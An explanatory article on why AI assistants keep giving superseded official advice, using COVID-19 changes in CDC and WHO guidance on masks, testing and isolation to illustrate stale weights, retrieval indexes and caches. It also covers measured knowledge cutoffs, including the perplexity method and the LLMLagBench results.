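# Keeping AI assistants current when official guidance changes during an emergency

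## How old advice survives in an assistant after officials change it

An AI assistant is a deployed system that answers questions in ordinary language, using either prepared scripts or, like ChatGPT, a language model. Many people now ask assistants health questions, and the right answer often depends on guidance, meaning advice from a body with recognised responsibility for the matter, such as a health agency. In an emergency, agencies may revise their guidance within weeks or days, and an assistant can keep giving the old version.

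Suppose a healthy person in the United States had asked an assistant "Should I wear a mask in public?" on Thursday, April 2, 2020, and again on Saturday, April 4. (Today's kind of assistant did not exist then.) *Should you wear mask in public if not sick with coronavirus?* (Neergaard, 2020) reported on April 1 that global health authorities said no, and that the US, amid a severe mask shortage, was keeping to that advice. On Friday evening, President Trump announced that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, now recommended cloth face coverings in places such as grocery stores (Michigan Public, 2020). To explain the change, CDC's *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* (2020) cited recent studies showing that people without symptoms could pass on the virus. An assistant that correctly answered "no" on Thursday would have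 been wrong to repeat that answer on Saturday, even though nothing in the assistant had changed.

The old "no" had become superseded advice, which is advice that officials issued and have since replaced, narrowed or withdrawn. A reversal is a change, like this one, that makes the official answer to a question the opposite of what it was. The validity interval of a piece of advice runs from the date it starts to apply to the date it stops, and for the CDC's old mask advice it ended on April 3. The update delay is the time between new guidance taking effect and an assistant's answers reflecting it.

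The reversal left some of the advice about masks unchanged. The CDC still reserved surgical masks and N95 respirators, which filter fine particles, for health workers. It described the cloth covering as voluntary. Someone who asked whether to buy N95s should have received the same answer on Saturday as on Thursday. An assistant that reversed all its advice about masks would have corrected its answer about cloth coverings but introduced an error about N95s.

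### Where an answer comes from

A language model is a program built around a very large set of numbers, called weights. In training, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the weights after each attempt. The old mask advice survives in the weights as a tendency to continue a question about whether to wear a mask the way the documents did, not as a dated entry that someone could open and correct. If the collection ended in March 2020, the answer in nearly all of those documents was "no".

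Three dates describe how recent this knowledge is. The stated cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of the training data. The effective cutoff is the date that the model's knowledge of a given subject or source reaches in tests, and it can vary by subject. The self-reported cutoff is the date the model produces when asked how recent its knowledge is, and it may not match either of the others.

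Organisations often adapt a model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Suppose a hospital group had fine-tuned a model on its patient leaflets in March 2020. Its copy would tend to follow the wording of those leaflets, even after the original developer released a newer model. To update the copy, someone would have to revise the leaflets and fine-tune again.

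Many assistants also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents when a user asks a question and give them to the model to answer from. This makes up for old weights if the documents are new. But a retrieval system searches an index, which is a stored copy of documents. If the index last copied the CDC's site on Thursday, it will still return Thursday's page on Saturday.

The operator, meaning the company or agency that runs the assistant, can add standing instructions that the model receives with every question. If an operator wrote in March that healthy callers need no mask, the model keeps receiving that old advice until someone edits the line. The operator may also keep a cache, a store of finished answers or precomputed model states that it reuses to save time and money. If the cache holds Thursday's reply to the mask question, a person who asks on Saturday can get that reply without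 the model composing a new one.

One assistant can hold several versions of the advice at once. On April 4, its weights and leaflets might have supported the answer "no", its index might have contained the new CDC page, and its cache might have held replies from before and after the change. A staff member who tested the assistant with a fresh question could have seen the correct answer while other users kept getting the old one from the cache.

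### Three different failures

Three quite different faults could cause a wrong answer on April 4. Someone who sees only the answer can't tell which one did, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

The assistant may not have the new advice. In that case, its training ended too early to include the April 3 text, and none of its documents, instructions or saved answers contain it. A scripted assistant fails in the same way when nobody has rewritten its script. To fix this, someone has to add the new guidance to the system.

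An assistant may also have both versions of the advice and give the old one. Its search may rank an old page above the new one, or the model may receive the new page and still repeat the advice it learned in training. Adding another copy of the new guidance may not help much. Someone has to remove the old text, mark it as replaced, or give the system a rule for preferring the later version.

When an assistant has access to both old and new advice, the wording of a question might affect which one it gives. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes a case from an Oxford researcher's study in which two users gave slightly different accounts of the same life-threatening condition. The chatbot told the user who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" to go to the emergency room, and told the other to take aspirin and stay home. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT,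 objected that the study had used an older version of its system. The case is only an analogy, since it concerns symptoms rather than the date of the advice, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone is getting the correct answer about masks because one user did.

The remaining fault is giving a user current advice meant for another place or group. "Wear a cloth covering" was current advice for a shopper in Ohio on April 4 but poor advice for a nurse on a hospital ward. It was also wrong for children under two, because the CDC advised against cloth coverings at that age. The CDC's decision did not change what authorities in other countries recommended. *Should I wear a face mask?* (2020), from South Africa's National Institute for Occupational Health, advised the general public against masks as of March 16.

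Even within the United States, the scope of the new advice was in dispute. The CDC recommended face coverings "especially in areas of significant community-based transmission", and a federal official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that the White House had pressed the agency to narrow the wording. A system that always picks the newest document can still apply current advice to the wrong people or places, so it also needs information about who is asking and where they are.

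### Superseded advice and misinformation

On April 27, 2020, more than three weeks after the CDC began advising people to wear masks in public, a Facebook user posted what looked like part of a web page from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center. It gave the CDC's old advice, that healthy people did not need masks, in the present tense. The post spread widely, and Facebook's system for combating misinformation flagged it. The PolitiFact fact-check *To fight COVID-19, CDC now says wear masks in public* (Kertscher, 2020) rated the claim False but noted that it had been the CDC's advice until April 3.

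Superseded advice differs from ordinary misinformation because it was correct when issued and carries names that people have good reason to trust, in this case the CDC's and a hospital's. Developers won't remove it by screening unreliable websites out of the training data, and a reader who checks whether the CDC gave this advice will find that it did.

Only the date shows that the advice is old, and dates are easy to lose. NIOH's sentence on masks opens with "As of 16 March, 2020". An assistant that condenses it to "masks are not recommended for the public" drops the words that would have warned a reader that the advice might be out of date.

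A person who goes into a shop without a mask seems to face the same risk whether an assistant's advice was outdated or invented, but the difference matters when the assistant corrects it. People who remember hearing the old advice from the CDC remember accurately, and an assistant that calls the advice false gives them a reason to distrust the assistant or the agency. "The CDC changed this on April 3" is more accurate and easier to accept. Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends* reported that the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, acknowledged on the day of the change that the government's mask guidance had confused Americans, so people needed this kind of help at the time.

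### Why emergencies are harder than ordinary change

Assistants also fall behind when agencies revise guidance outside emergencies. How much this matters depends partly on the change rate, the average number of revisions to a piece of guidance per unit of time. *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) records that the World Health Organization replaced its April 6 mask guidance on June 5, 60 days later. If revisions kept coming at that pace, an assistant with an update delay of three days would be out of date 5 percent of the time. The same delay would leave it out of date 43 percent of the time if the advice changed every week, and less than 0.2 percent of the time if it changed every five years. Some bodies now publish living guidelines, which they revise continually as evidence arrives, with a date on each version. These have a high change rate by design, so a delay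 that was harmless with guidelines that are revised less often may not be harmless with them.

People also tend to ask about a rule when they hear that it has changed, which is when an assistant is most likely to be out of date. *State of the Prompt*, a Rutgers University study of a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by a panel of volunteers, offers some evidence that questions cluster around events. Conversations about politics rose and fell with the news, and those about sports with the big games. The data cover July 2025 to June 2026, a period with no emergency on the scale of COVID-19, so we can only guess how much questions would surge during one.

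Old advice also survives because little has been written about the new advice at first. On the evening of April 3, there were only a one-page CDC document and a handful of news reports on the new advice, compared with months of leaflets, web pages and articles giving the old advice. People who explain a change also usually repeat the advice it replaced, so the number of copies of the old advice can keep growing after officials have withdrawn it. Kertscher's fact-check, for example, quotes the old advice in full in order to correct it.

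Official archives are another source of old advice. The CDC's online archive keeps documents in their original form so that the public can consult them, and its entry for the April 3 recommendation has a notice at the top directing readers to the latest information. A program that copies the body of the document but skips the notice ends up with an undated instruction from a trusted agency. The CDC wrote in the April 3 document that it would make additional recommendations as the evidence developed, so the new advice was provisional from the start.

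### Counting old answers

A rough count of the old answers that an assistant gives after a change needs only three numbers:

old answers = questions per day × days of delay × share answered from old material

If an assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, new guidance takes three days to reach it, and 40 percent of its answers in that time draw on old material, it gives 10,000 × 3 × 0.40 = 12,000 old answers. Halving either the delay or the percentage halves that total. An operator who cannot make new guidance arrive sooner can therefore do just as much good by clearing the cache or removing old pages from the index.

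The formula treats every day as alike, and in an emergency this probably makes the count too low. Suppose the same 30,000 questions come mostly on the first day, when the assistant is also at its worst. In this invented example the average is still 10,000 questions a day, and the average of the three daily shares is still 40 percent:

| Day after the change | Questions | Share answered from old material | Old answers |
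|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 80% | 16,000 |
| 2 | 7,000 | 30% | 2,100 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 10% | 300 |
| Total | 30,000 | | 18,400 |

The total is 50% larger than the simple estimate, and nearly all of it falls on the first day. Neither number measures harm, because some old answers will still be correct, as with the N95 question, and some people will ignore what they read.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week brought health questions to ChatGPT in July 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* put the weekly number at 230 million in January. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put the daily number at more than 40 million, also in January.

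These are the company's own counts for one product, but surveys of the US public also suggest widespread use. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 34 percent use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The most common reason was to get information quickly, and 15 percent of adults use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32 percent had done so in the past year. In the Pew survey, use falls with age, from 44 percent of adults under 30 to 17 percent of those 65 and over. In an outbreak of a disease like COVID-19, which was most dangerous to old people, many of those at greatest risk might get an assistant's answer through a younger relative.

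Few users seem likely to catch an outdated answer themselves. In the Rutgers University data, people asked for evidence in 0.22 percent of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36 percent. These rates may differ in health conversations, but they would have to be far higher for users' own checking to make up for a slow update.

None of these figures is limited to questions about one piece of guidance. If one in a thousand of the 40 million daily users asked about the new mask advice, that would be 40,000 questions a day. Over the same three days, at the same 40 percent rate, 48,000 answers would be based on the old advice.

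## How official advice changed during COVID-19

The mask reversal of April 2020 was one of many changes in official advice that an assistant would have had to keep up with during the pandemic. Officials also limited advice to particular groups, changed numbers, withdrew advice without replacing it, and took down text posted by mistake. An updating method can work well for one kind of change and badly for another, so the table below lists the kind of each change as well as its date.

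| Date | Old advice | New advice | Reason officials gave | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2020 | CDC: healthy people need no mask | Wear a cloth covering in shops and similar places | People without symptoms can spread the virus | Reversal |
| June 5, 2020 | WHO: healthy people need a mask only when caring for a sick person | Governments should encourage masks in some settings where the virus is spreading | Evolving evidence | Reversal with conditions |
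| June 15, 2020 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA): doctors may give hydroxychloroquine to some hospital patients | Authorisation revoked | Unlikely to work, and risky | Withdrawal without replacement |
| August 24, 2020 | CDC: test all close contacts | Most contacts without symptoms do not necessarily need a test | None at the time | Reversal |
| September 18, 2020 | The August advice | Test all close contacts | People without symptoms can spread the virus | Reversal |
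| September 21, 2020 | CDC: the virus commonly spreads in aerosols (posted September 18) | Earlier text about droplets restored | A draft went up by mistake | Text posted in error |
| May 13, 2021 | CDC: everyone should wear a mask in indoor public places | Fully vaccinated people can stop | Vaccines work well and reduce spread | Narrowing to a group |
| July 27, 2021 | The May advice | Everyone should wear one indoors where transmission is substantial or high | Vaccinated people can spread the Delta variant | Reversal for some places |
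| December 27, 2021 | CDC: isolate for ten days | Isolate for five, then wear a mask for five | Most spread happens early | Change of number |
| March 1, 2024 | CDC: isolate for five days | Stay home until fever has gone for 24 hours and symptoms are improving | Fewer hospitalisations and deaths | Number replaced by a condition |

### Reversals

The CDC's advice on testing people who had been near an infected person but felt well changed twice in under a month. Until late August 2020, the agency recommended a test for all of them. On August 24, the CDC's *Overview of Testing for SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19)* (2020) began advising them that they "do not necessarily need a test". The agency did not announce the change or explain its reasoning, according to The Hill's *CDC says asymptomatic people don't need testing, draws criticism from experts*. The summary of changes at the top of the page did not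 show that the advice was different, since the entry for that day mentioned only edits to the testing categories "to focus on testing considerations".

On September 18, the CDC replaced the sentence with "You need a test." It listed this under "Clarifications", although it had listed earlier changes under "Revisions". It wrote that the new text "further reinforces" the need to test people without symptoms, although for 25 days it had advised most of them that they could go without a test. The CDC's *Lab Update* (2020), a notice to laboratories two days later, has "New Clarification" in its title but "revised its guidance" in its first sentence. A program that used such labels to judge urgency could easily have ranked this update near the bottom.

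AP's *CDC reverses controversial advice about who should be tested for novel coronavirus* noted that the September advice was essentially a return to the advice before August. An assistant updated on September 1 would therefore have become wrong on September 18, when one that had not been updated all summer would have become correct again. An operator who had deleted the July page as obsolete would have lost the text closest to the new advice. Keeping every version, with the dates it was in force, is safer, provided that the assistant answers only from the current one.

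The August sentence also had exceptions. Vulnerable people might still need a test, and so might anyone whose doctor or state or local health officials recommended one. In a state that still tested all contacts, the correct answer was "get tested" even under the CDC's wording. AP shortened the sentence to "people who didn't feel sick didn't need to get tested", and an assistant asked for a brief answer could also omit the exceptions.

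WHO's reversal on masks was less complete than the CDC's. In its June 5 document, WHO advised governments to encourage masks in specific settings, such as public transport, in areas where the virus was spreading. UNifeed's *WHO / COVID-19 Briefing* (2020) reported that WHO's Director-General, Tedros Ghebreyesus, attributed the update to "evolving evidence". But WHO also wrote that it still had no direct evidence from studies of COVID-19 in healthy people in the community that masks for everyone worked. It had relied on studies of spread without symptoms, observations from countries where people already wore masks, people's preferences, and the difficulty of keeping a distance. An assistant that gave the new advice correctly but explained it by saying "new studies proved that masks work" would have misstated WHO's reasons.

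WHO was also writing for governments. A shopper who asked whether to wear a mask needed to know what their own government had decided, which they could not learn from WHO's change alone.

### Advice for some people and places

After some changes, the correct answer depended on the person. In its June 2020 guidance, WHO suggested a fabric mask for a healthy 40-year-old on a crowded bus and a medical mask for a 65-year-old on the same bus. An assistant that did not know the person's age could only ask or give both answers.

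*Occurrences of Workplace Violence Related to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Marsh, Rocheleau and colleagues, 2022) records that on May 13, 2021, CDC director Rochelle Walensky said fully vaccinated people could stop wearing masks indoors. After that, advising someone about masks also required knowing whether they were vaccinated and where they were going, since a federal order from February still required masks on buses, trains and planes.

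Only 75 days later, on July 27, the CDC recommended masks indoors for everyone in areas of substantial or high transmission. The correct answer for a given county could now change when new case numbers came out, even if the CDC had not edited its guidance. An index with the latest guidance page would also have needed the latest case numbers. The agency kept county benchmarks for masks in one form or another until March 2024, as CBS News reported in *CDC shortens 5-day COVID isolation, updates guidance on masks and testing* (2024).

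Official advice also differed from the law. In August 2021, just after the CDC had extended its mask advice again, only 14 percent of states had a mask mandate, the lowest monthly share that Marsh and colleagues report. So in much of the country, "Does the CDC recommend a mask here?" and "Do I have to wear one?" had different answers. People cared about the second question. Marsh and colleagues found 408 incidents of violence or harassment at work in news reports from March 2020 to August 2021, and 64 percent involved a dispute over masks. The researchers could not determine whether the CDC's changes had caused any of the incidents.

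### Changed numbers

Even replacing one number with another could be difficult, because the CDC used similar numbers for different situations. On its testing page of September 18, 2020, the CDC told people ill with COVID-19 to isolate for at least ten days after symptoms began, and told contacts who felt well to stay away from others for 14 days, even after a negative test. In December 2020, it offered contacts shorter options of ten days, or seven with a negative test. "Ten days" could then be right for either group, but for different reasons and counted from different events.

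*Summary of Guidance Review* (Schuchat, 2021), an internal review by the CDC's principal deputy director, lists updates from February 2021 warning that patients with severely weakened immune systems could remain infectious for more than 20 days. An assistant that gave every patient the usual number of days, without this exception, would have been wrong for this especially vulnerable group.

At the end of 2021, the CDC cut isolation to five days for people who had no symptoms or were getting better, followed by five days of wearing a mask around others. In March 2024, it replaced the five days at home with advice to stay home until symptoms were improving and the person had gone 24 hours without a fever or fever-reducing medicine, and then to take extra precautions for five days. Because both versions mention five days, an assistant that still gave the outdated advice to "isolate for five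 days" could cite a current page containing the words "five days".

CBS News also reported the agency's reasons. Hospitalisations and deaths had fallen, and states and countries that had already shortened isolation had not seen increases in either. Mandy Cohen, by then the director, said people were more likely to follow simpler advice. The CDC did not change its guidance for health care facilities, so the new rule for the public did not apply to a nurse asking about work.

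### Withdrawals and mistakes

When an agency withdraws advice without replacing it, there may be no new text for an assistant to find. On March 28, 2020, for example, the US medicines regulator, the FDA, authorised emergency use of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with COVID-19. It revoked the authorisation on June 15 after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work against the disease and that its possible benefits no longer outweighed its risks, which included heart-rhythm problems. The drug remained approved for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. An assistant that learned only "hydroxychloroquine is no longer authorised" could have frightened a lupus patient into stopping a medicine they needed.

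According to Schuchat, the CDC posted a document on its website on July 23, 2020 about the importance of reopening schools, and removed it on October 29. From April 16, 2020 until February 7, 2021, the CDC also linked to the White House's plan for reopening the country. If an assistant's index keeps a copy of a page after the agency removes it, the copy looks just as official as before, and a program that checks only for new pages won't detect the removal.

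An assistant that updates quickly will also pick up guidance posted by mistake. On Friday, September 18, 2020, the same day as the testing reversal, the CDC posted text stating that the virus commonly spread through aerosols, which are particles small enough to linger in the air. The agency took the text down by midday on Monday. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that Jay Butler, the CDC's deputy director for infectious disease, said an early draft had gone up "without any technical review" and called it "a failure of process at CDC".

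A program that checked the CDC's website that Saturday would have found two pages with important changes from the day before. The agency had posted one of the changes by mistake, and nothing in the wording would have shown which. Waiting three days before adopting new text would have avoided the erroneous change, but would also have kept the old testing advice in use three days longer. A better precaution might be to adopt new text at once, keep checking the page, and be ready to undo the change.

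The withdrawn text was not obviously wrong. WHYY's *CDC publishes — then withdraws — guidance on aerosol spread of coronavirus* reported that researchers who had suspected aerosol spread for months welcomed it, though one of them, Linsey Marr of Virginia Tech, was surprised by how strongly the CDC had put it. But a CDC official said the text did not "reflect our current state of knowledge", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *COVID-19 guidance on airborne transmission was posted by mistake, CDC says*. On October 5, two weeks after the withdrawal, the agency published a scientific brief that accepted airborne spread in some circumstances. During those two weeks, an assistant could accurately have said that the CDC had withdrawn the text and was revising it, but not that the CDC had found aerosol spread to be a myth.

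Officials can also disagree about what counts as a mistake. According to an October 2022 staff report from the Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, the CDC posted guidance for religious communities on May 22, 2020 and replaced it the following night. Robert Redfield, the director at the time, told the subcommittee that the CDC had first posted an "incorrect version" by mistake. But Butler, who was running the agency's COVID-19 response that spring, compared the two versions and wrote to staff that the replacement was "not good public health". The White House had edited the replacement, removing references to face coverings and suggestions for virtual services, among other things.

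### Why officials changed their advice

Few critics of the agencies object to advice simply because it changes. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As CDC reverses itself on COVID-19, Americans are losing trust*, Esther Chernak, a public health professor at Drexel University, cited the early mask advice as an example of a change that followed the evidence. She worried about changes driven by non-scientists and about sudden changes without a clear explanation.

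The evidence on masks changed, though it never became strong. *Evolution of WHO COVID-19 mask guidelines amid intense demands for rapid advice* (Ford, Hurwitz and colleagues, 2024) reports that WHO based its first two documents on masks on guidance for SARS and MERS, earlier diseases caused by related viruses. The number of published studies on masks quadrupled from 2019 to 2020, but many were of poor quality. Results from two large randomised trials of masks against COVID-19 in the community arrived only in 2021, after WHO and the CDC had changed their advice.

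Shortages also influenced the advice, and officials sometimes mixed concerns about supply with claims about effectiveness. In early March 2020, the US Surgeon General urged the public on Twitter not to buy masks, suggesting both that they would not work and that health workers needed them. Laestadius, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online National Health Agency Mask Guidance for the Public*, warned that people who had heard masks described as a health risk might struggle to understand why officials now encouraged them. An assistant that had repeated only the claim that masks don't work would have had to contradict itself in April. If it had given the shortage as the reason, it could have explained that cloth coverings did not use up hospital supplies.

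Political pressure is harder to assess because much of the detailed evidence comes from party staff. The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis concluded that Trump administration officials had weakened the August testing page to reduce testing. Schuchat's review supports part of this conclusion. It lists the page among documents that people outside the CDC had developed or finalised, but does not give their reasons for the change. Brett Giroir, who led the federal testing effort, defended the page that August as the CDC's own action and said the aim was appropriate testing, not less testing.

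Republicans made a similar charge about the next administration. In an October 2022 memo, staff for the Select Subcommittee Republicans (2022) wrote that the CDC had shown a teachers' union a draft of its February 2021 school guidance and, at the union's request, added a provision that made closures more likely. Henry Walke, a career CDC scientist, told the subcommittee's staff that this degree of coordination with an outside organisation was "uncommon". Walensky had said in 2021 that the consultation was routine.

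An assistant can report what the official advice was on a given day without settling either dispute. But the disputes are a reason not to explain every change by saying the science changed. If the agency gave a reason, the assistant can attribute it to the agency, and if the agency gave none, as on August 24, the assistant can say so.

### Keeping track of the documents

From January 2020 to October 2023, WHO issued 21 updates to its mask guidance, or about one every two months. Several extended the guidance to new people or situations, such as children in August 2020 and physical exercise in December 2020, so the answer to any one question did not necessarily change with each update. Someone maintaining an assistant would still have had to read every update to see which answers it affected.

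WHO first issued interim guidance as separate documents, then moved to a living guideline in December 2021. It also published question-and-answer pages, infographics and videos, and all of this material had to be kept consistent. WHO set up a committee to check its COVID-19 documents against each other, and by March 2023 the committee had reviewed 1,374 of them. That averages about eight a week even if the committee started in January 2020. Ford and colleagues, several of whom work for WHO, conclude that the organisation showed it could update advice quickly and still meet minimum standards. They also call for a way to get feedback on emergency guidelines in real time, so that authors can clarify them.

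When Walensky took over the CDC in January 2021, she asked Schuchat, the agency's second-in-command, to check that its COVID-19 guidance was based on evidence and free of politics. Staff had by then written thousands of documents, including many adaptations of the main guidance for particular audiences. Schuchat found it difficult to tell whether a new document was a major update or a very minor one. Pages gave the date of the previous version, but what was new in them "was difficult to find". An outside developer trying to keep an AI assistant current would probably have had even more trouble.

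Schuchat recommended including a clear summary of changes with each update and reviewing the major guidance at least every three months. She also proposed more consistent links for "reusable elements", such as the quarantine period and the definition of a close contact, which appeared in many documents. If 40 pages each state that quarantine lasts 14 days, someone has to edit all 40 when the number changes, and any page they miss will contradict the rest. Linking all 40 to a single page that gives the number would reduce the work to one edit.

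This would help assistants too, but it has drawbacks. A program that copies the 40 pages without following the links will have no number, which is safer than an old one but not much use to the person asking. A mistake on the shared page, like the draft of September 18, would affect all 40 at once. Schuchat also wanted partner organisations to take over more of the adaptations, so that the CDC's scientific staff could do more important work. The agency would then have fewer pages to update, but there would be more copies of its advice on websites it could not edit.

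In a statement accompanying the review, Walensky said the agency's health information "cannot be vulnerable to undue influence" (Axios, *CDC review*, 2021). The review's practical recommendations probably matter more for assistants. The August testing page was on the website for 25 days with a change summary that left out the change, which would have caused trouble for a developer no matter who had written it.

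### Different countries on the same day

Even a perfect record of one agency's changes would not have given an assistant the right answer for everyone, because advice differed between countries. Laestadius and colleagues compared the mask advice on national health agencies' websites in 25 countries and regions with large numbers of cases. On March 30, 2020, nine recommended masks in public or in poorly ventilated places, and 16 advised the general public against them. An assistant should have told someone in Japan or Malaysia that the national agency recommended masks, and someone in Singapore or France that it advised against them.

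The agencies also disagreed about fabric masks. Austria accepted them as equivalent to other masks, Hong Kong advised against them as inadequate, and 17 of the 25 agencies did not address them. Some of the differences may have reflected how far the epidemic had progressed or how many masks each country had. But seven agencies warned that masks could increase the wearer's risk or give a false sense of security, so the agencies also seem to have disagreed about the effects of wearing masks. The comparison covers only websites, so it may miss advice that agencies gave elsewhere, and it may contain translation errors because the researchers sometimes relied on Google Translate.

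Countries also changed their advice while the researchers were reading it. On March 30, Austria removed a statement that disposable masks "are not an effective protection" and began recommending masks in places such as supermarkets. Sweden, by contrast, deleted a statement that masks could help stop people with symptoms from spreading the virus. An assistant that noticed a trend towards masks and assumed Sweden was following it would have been wrong.

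The nine and the 16 add up to 25 only because Bahrain is in neither group and Iran is in both. Bahrain's agency neither recommended nor discouraged masks for healthy people in public. Iran's health agency had posted new guidance recommending masks by March 29, but the older document discouraging them was still on the same website.

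## Knowledge cutoffs and old advice in a model's weights

If a developer had gathered web pages for training at the end of March 2020, the collection could have included both the Iranian health agency's old document on masks and the new one that replaced it. Training adjusts a model's weights to predict both texts, even when one has replaced the other. The model's answer then depends partly on how often each version, and other text that agreed with it, appeared in the collection.

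A model can give outdated advice even when its training data include the guidance that replaced it. An operator can't tell from the stated cutoff how much of that data comes from the last few months before it, or whether that was enough to outweigh years of older text.

### Why old text outnumbers new text

Older advice has had longer to spread. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) measured this for reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of studies on a medical question and updates many of its reviews as evidence arrives. They searched for each review's title in Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) used to train the model OLMo 2. The earliest reviews had the most mentions, and the average number fell almost steadily with each later year of publication.

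New batches of training text can also contain old pages. Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages. Each batch is dated by when the pages were copied, which may be years after they were written. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) traced versions of Wikipedia articles through several open training collections and found that a batch from 2023 contained many versions going back as far as 2016. One collection, RedPajama, included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet more than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in the collection were versions from before 2023. A hospital page written in March 2020 and never updated can enter a 2023 batch in the same way.

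Developers run programs to remove duplicates, but these catch fewer than one might expect. In C4, a heavily cleaned batch of web text from April 2019, Cheng and colleagues found a pair of documents that differed only in spacing and other pairs that differed only in their citation numbers. RefinedWeb excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its articles on other websites got in anyway. Copies of official health advice probably get through too, because hospitals, schools and local newspapers all reproduce it with a few words changed.

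### Finding out which version a model has learned

Cheng and colleagues estimated effective cutoffs with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. At each token, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a perplexity of 1. A perplexity of 4 means the model did about as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. Text that closely resembles what the model saw often in training gets a low score. The researchers therefore fed each model many dated versions of the same document and took the date of the version with the lowest perplexity as the effective cutoff.

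Here is an invented example. A health agency has published three versions of a four-word instruction, and a developer gives January 2022 as the cutoff of its model. Treat each word as one token, and suppose the model gives "Isolate", "for" and "days" a probability of one-half each in every version. Only the number differs:

| Version | Text | Probability of the number | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
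| March 2020 | Isolate for seven days | 1/8 | 2.8 |
| July 2020 | Isolate for ten days | 1/2 | 2.0 |
| December 2021 | Isolate for five days | 1/32 | 4.0 |

For the July version, the four probabilities multiply to 1/16, and the fourth root of 16 is 2. This is the lowest of the three scores, so the effective cutoff for this page is July 2020, 18 months before the stated cutoff. The December text has left some trace in the weights, since the model assigns "five" a probability of 1/32, but it will most likely answer "ten" when asked how long to isolate.

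A single page gives only a rough date. The agency left "ten days" in place from July 2020 until December 2021, so a model whose knowledge of the page stopped in November 2021 would produce the same scores. Cheng and colleagues reduced this problem by using monthly versions of 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They averaged the scores for each month after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5 percent. The lowest point was not always sharp, and they advise reading it as a spread of dates.

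Three models trained on a collection called the Pile did best on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. RedPajama's model did best on versions from mid-2019, more than three years older than the copy its developers had added. A model trained only on RefinedWeb did best on versions from around January 2020, although its web pages ran to February 2023.

The researchers also tested models whose web text ended in 2020 on New York Times articles. Perplexity rose for articles from early 2020 onwards, as the stated dates suggested it would. Each article is a separate document with its own date, whereas an encyclopedia entry exists in many competing versions. Guidance is more like the encyclopedia entry, because agencies often edit it in place, as the CDC did with its testing page. A model could be quite accurate about a given month's news and still be years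 out of date on an agency's page.

Better removal of duplicates might not fix this. The Pile's developers deliberately included their copy of Wikipedia three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of the Pythia model trained without these repeats, its effective cutoff was earlier than the ordinary version's, because the older copies from the web now counted for more. A developer could deliberately repeat current health guidance to strengthen it, but the next time the agency changed its guidance, the model would have learned the superseded version especially well.

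### Tests with dated news questions

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, so the method is largely limited to open models. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench*, a test that needs only the model's answers. They had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025, then selected by hand 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the event, such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. They rejected predictable ones, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

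That left about seven questions for each week. The instructions told each model to write "I don't know" when it did not know, and a second language model scored the answers from 0 to 2. Its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 500 questions. An algorithm then looked for dates at which the average score dropped suddenly, with a penalty for each extra drop so that it would not react to every bad week. The results for three models show how far the three kinds of cutoff can diverge:

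| Model | Stated cutoff | Sudden drops in score | Self-reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | Late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | April 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |

In the simplest case, Grok-4 scored about 1.7 until late 2024, close to the cutoff xAI gives. Only the cutoff in the model's own answers was wrong, by about a year. An operator who asked the model instead of reading the documentation would have thought it more out of date than it was.

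GPT-OSS-120B is more worrying for anyone who relies on the stated date. Its average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before the end of its training data. It declined to answer only 32 percent of the questions about events after that drop, and mostly failed on the rest. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 percent of the questions about events after December 2024, so it would at least have given users few wrong answers about them.

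Refusals complicate the measurement, however, because developers often train models to decline questions about anything after a certain date, and such a model might have learned more than its answers show. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a possible example. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, reported no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers added an instruction that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They concede that it may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

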